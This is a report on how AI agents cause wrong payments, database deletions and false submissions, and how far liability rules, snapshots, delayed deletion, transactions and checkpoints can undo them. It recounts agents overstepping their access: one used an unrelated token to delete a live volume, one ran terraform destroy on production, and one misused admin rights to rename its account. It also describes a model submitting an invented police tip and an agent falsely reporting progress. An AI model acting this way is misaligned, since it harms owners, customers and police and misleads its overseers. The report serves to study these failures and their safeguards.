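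The headline overstates what AP2 prevents. If the agent can pay only through AP2 and the user has signed nothing that permits the purchase, the payment company should refuse the payment. The protocol offers no protection if the agent can use a card stored in the user's shop account, because that purchase may never involve a mandate. It might also fail if the user earlier signed a limit that covers the shirt and has not expired.

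The criticism is fair on refunds. A mandate does not entitle anyone to their money back, and it can weaken the user's case. If the user signed a limit of $200 and the agent paid $199 instead of $150, the record shows that the user authorised a payment of that size. The record is better evidence for the user if the agent paid $299 and a company failed to check the payment against the limit.

### Who pays when an agent pays the wrong sum

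Current American law gives the customer little protection against the bank. The table summarises *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm Goodwin.

| Type of payment | Position of a customer whose agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | The law presumes the payment was authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
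| Consumer credit card | Probably authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Generally binding if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

The third row applies to the bookkeeper whose agent sends $20,000 instead of $200. If the bank followed its procedure, the company will probably have to recover the excess from the supplier or claim against whoever provided the agent. The credit card rule is more generous, but it concerns what the customer bought, so it fits an unwanted purchase better than an overpaid bill.

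The law on claims against the agent's provider is unsettled. Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the first question in such a dispute is whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it. This is easy to answer when a payment exceeds a stated limit, but harder when the instruction leaves the agent some discretion, as a standing grocery order does. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

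Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match those instructions and keep records. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the rules as also making the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling disputed charges, says in *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* that Visa's October 2026 rules set no special procedure for disputes about agents. The ordinary rules for online card payments apply, and a merchant that loses a dispute usually pays.

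American Express has gone furthest in protecting customers, promising in April 2026 to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered and must have sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. The company described this protection as a future benefit and had not yet published its list of registered agents. How it will treat wrong amounts within the customer's signed limit may matter most, because the limit cannot block those errors.

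The problem has been smaller in Britain so far. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* explains that fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available there, largely because payment rules require the customer's active consent at the point of sale. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the shop's order and the final charge.

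## Wrong targets in computer operations and what rollback recovered

A limit can stop a payment that is far too large, but a command to delete a database has no amount to check, only a target such as an identifier or a file. The same command can be routine on a test copy and disastrous on the live system. In two incidents in early 2026, coding agents deleted live databases because their commands had the wrong target. Both owners recovered their data, but only because their hosting companies had copies that the owners could not see.

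### The PocketOS volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it met a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, found one in an unrelated file and sent this request:

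```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether environments shared the volume ID. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact whatever the real cause. The explanation also does not show whether the agent chose the wrong ID or chose one with wider effects than it expected. The string "3d2c42fb" does not indicate whether the volume is live or a test copy.

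Railway's API accepted the request because the token was valid. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, including some tied to one project and environment. He says the setup process did not make the choice obvious, and this token had access to the whole account. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could presumably still have deleted its volume, so the job called for a token that could only change domains.

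Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The volume's backups had disappeared with it, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

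Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered everything and explains that the company keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. He does not say how long recovery took, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that the data was back, so it took between 30 hours and about six days.

In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, another Railway customer asked for any surviving copy of a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab's description implies that Railway had offsite copies of that customer's data too. If so, recovery may have depended partly on how hard the company looked for them.

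### A delete command without an identifier

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing DataTalks.Club's course platform on 26 February 2026. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers, databases and networks in the cloud. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file. The command `terraform destroy` needs no identifier because it deletes everything listed in whichever state file is in use.

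1. Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the platform's existing setup. His agent, Claude Code, advised keeping them separate, but sharing would save $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of the platform and began to build it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.
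4. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The old file listed the live platform.
5. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, explaining that this would be a cleaner way to remove what Terraform had created.

The agent's reasoning was right for the earlier state file. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but the missing state file caused only the duplicates. The live platform became the target once the old file was in place. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command and let it run because it sounded logical. He would have had to know that the file had changed to object.

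The database and all its visible snapshots were gone by about 11 p.m. Grigorev bought faster support from his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows of course answers. The last nightly snapshot he knew of was from 2 a.m., so up to 21 hours of submissions could have been missing, although he does not report any loss.

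Prisma, a database software company, cites a similar case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed at the live database. It also points out that when a warning stops an automatic run, the tool's error message may include the option that overrides the warning, such as `--force`. An agent trying to finish its task is likely to use that option. Detailed error messages can help agents correct a bad filter, but error messages for destructive commands should not include how to override the safeguard.

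Some test evidence suggests that agents choose destructive commands too readily. Hu, Tang and colleagues built *SABER*, a benchmark of 716 tasks in isolated software projects (unrelated to Amazon's safeguard of the same name). In some tasks, the agent can choose between a targeted change and a needlessly broad one, such as resetting a whole database. All 13 models tested, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had harmful violation rates above 54%. Those rates also cover tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the project, so they do not show how often agents make this mistake unprompted.

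### An invented tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 opened random web pages, made up a task for each and carried it out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website contained no description of the perpetrator, according to the passages of Anthropic's report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

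The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. Input checks on the police form could not have caught the problem either, because any sentence is a valid entry in a text box. Unlike the deletions, this case had no correct value for the model to enter, because it had witnessed nothing. It should not have submitted the form.

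Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. It was fortunate that the tip was not forwarded, because it reads like a short witness statement. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

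Anthropic could not roll this action back because the record was in someone else's system. It could only notify the police. If a detective had pursued the tip in July, the time spent on it would have been lost. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and related incidents as minimal. The company has nevertheless turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A narrower safeguard would have been to make the test software block form submissions, regardless of the model's instructions.

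### Snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Restoring it undoes later errors, but also removes every correct change made since. It can also create new errors where the restored system no longer agrees with another. When PocketOS restored a three-month-old snapshot, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the two sets of records to take weeks.

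Snapshots also expire. Railway's *Backups* guide lists three schedules: daily snapshots kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If a customer uses all three and an agent enters a wrong value, only snapshots made before the error are clean. The table shows which clean snapshots the customer can count on having.

| When someone finds the error | Clean copy certain to remain | Correct work lost from before the error |
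|---|---|---|
| Within 5 days | Daily | Up to 1 day |
| Within 20 days | Weekly | Up to 7 days |
| Within 59 days | Monthly | Up to 30 days |
| After 89 days | None | Restoring is impossible |

The limits are shorter than the retention periods because the last clean copy may have been old when the error occurred. For example, a weekly copy made seven days before the error expires 20 days after the error. Between 59 and 89 days after the error, the outcome depends on the date of the last monthly copy. In every case, the customer also loses the correct work done since the error, unless somebody enters it again.

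A snapshot also helps only if the command that deletes the data doesn't delete the snapshot too. In both deletions, the same action removed the data and the backups that the owner could see. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, software also builds a new database from the latest automatic backup, runs a simple query on it and keeps it in reserve until the next day. This tests whether the backup can be restored, which he had never fully tested before the incident.

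### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion hides or disables data first and erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API erased volumes at once, and the agent used the API. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay. The company now also delays deleting backups. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, so the delay would probably have spared PocketOS most of the disruption.

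The delay protects only against deletion. If an agent replaces a correct delivery date with a wrong one, no waiting period begins. Abdelwahab also overstates the protection from Railway's tool server for agents when he writes that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Predefined tools limit what an agent can do, but a wrong volume ID would still be a valid argument for a permitted tool.

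Grigorev also switched on deletion protection, which blocks a deletion until someone turns it off. He notes that a command can turn it off too. An agent with enough permissions could therefore remove the protection and then delete the database, much as it might add `--force`.

### Transactions

A database transaction groups changes so that the database makes all of them or none. Suppose an agent moves 10 units of stock from one warehouse to another. The transaction subtracts 10 from the first warehouse's record and adds 10 to the second's. If the addition fails, the database cancels the subtraction, so the 10 units are not lost from the records.

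This also lets software check the result before making it permanent. A rule could cancel the transaction if it left either warehouse with negative stock or changed the total. But if the agent named the wrong destination, both records would still change consistently and the total would stay the same. Once the database has committed the transaction, it can no longer do that kind of rollback.

A transaction normally covers only one database. If the agent also emails a courier about the move, cancelling the database changes does not recall the email. It is safer to finish the checks and commit the changes before sending the message.

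Railway has a comparable feature that collects changes to a project in a list and applies them only after the user reviews and deploys them. Like the dashboard's 48-hour delay, this feature could not help PocketOS because the agent sent its request straight to the API.

### A refund that leaves a trace

When software cannot restore the earlier state, an operator can sometimes cancel the effect with a second action, called a compensating action. Suppose an agent charges a customer $200 instead of $20, and the payment company takes 2.9% plus 30 cents on every charge and keeps that fee when the shop refunds a charge. The shop can refund the extra $180, or refund everything and charge $20 again.

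| | Correct charge | Refund $180 | Refund $200, then charge $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's final cost | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Entries on the card statement | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fees the shop pays | $0.88 | $6.10 | $6.98 |
| Amount the shop keeps | $19.12 | $13.90 | $13.02 |

Both repairs give the customer the right final cost, so a check of the net amount would find nothing wrong. But the shop has lost more than $5, and the customer was without $180 until the refund arrived. If the shop awards loyalty points, the customer may still have points for a $200 purchase. Somebody has to find and correct each of these effects separately.

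The trace lets an accountant see both the mistake and the correction. Erasing the wrong charge would leave the shop's records inconsistent with the bank's.

A compensating action is a new tool call, so a refund can have the wrong unit or go through twice, just as a charge can. The agent or operator also has to know whether the original charge succeeded, and after a timeout they may not.

### Restoring the agent instead of the system

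Some agent software saves checkpoints of the agent's state, such as its conversation, plan and notes. Restoring a checkpoint can remove a false belief, but it does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. While logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would have let the agent try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

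Rollback can cause new errors. The study cites work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions that had already taken effect, including payments. An idempotency key may not prevent this, because the model writes the request again. If the software derives the key from the request's text, a slightly different wording produces a different key.

In the same study, an LLM annotator read 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. It judged that restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them (37%). In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared information outside the agent's own state.

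Even the 35 is optimistic, because someone must first notice the error. The annotator also listed every kind of control that would have both detected the error and been able to act on it. Checkpoints were on that list for only one run, since saving a state does not reveal that it is wrong.

| Control | Runs it could have reached (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 |
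| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the actual system | 41 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 |
| Checkpoint | 1 |

The researchers did not rerun the agents with any of the controls, so these are judgments about what might have worked. The figure for independent judges is especially uncertain because real judges often missed errors when they lacked the right records. No person checked a sample of the annotations. In 92 of the runs, the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show how often rollback would repair a deleted database or a wrong payment.

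### Why rollback depends on early detection

In the runs that had numbered steps, the error typically entered after 18% of the run and became visible after a further 67%, also a typical figure. In a run of 30 steps, that would mean an error at about step 5 and a symptom about 20 steps later. An operator who waits for the symptom has to discard or recheck every step in between.

In a business, other people also act on the wrong value before anyone corrects it. Suppose an agent prices an item at $12 instead of $21, and the shop sells 40 a day. If somebody notices within an hour, the shop has perhaps two orders to deal with. After 20 days, it has sold 800 items for $7,200 too little. The shop could restore a snapshot from before the error, but that would delete 800 real orders. It can correct the price for future customers, but to recover the $7,200 it would have to ask earlier customers for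 another $9 per item, and many would reasonably refuse.

Rollback would be less useful for most wrong values than the two deleted databases suggest. A missing database stops a service within minutes, so the owners began looking for copies almost at once. The false tip didn't interrupt any service, and Anthropic took 72 days to find it, while Railway allows only two days to undo a deletion. A wrong price or delivery date is more like the tip. To recover from such an error, the operator needs a check that finds it before the old copies expire and a record of every outside action that depended on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that agent software often keeps no record of which outside effects have already happened.
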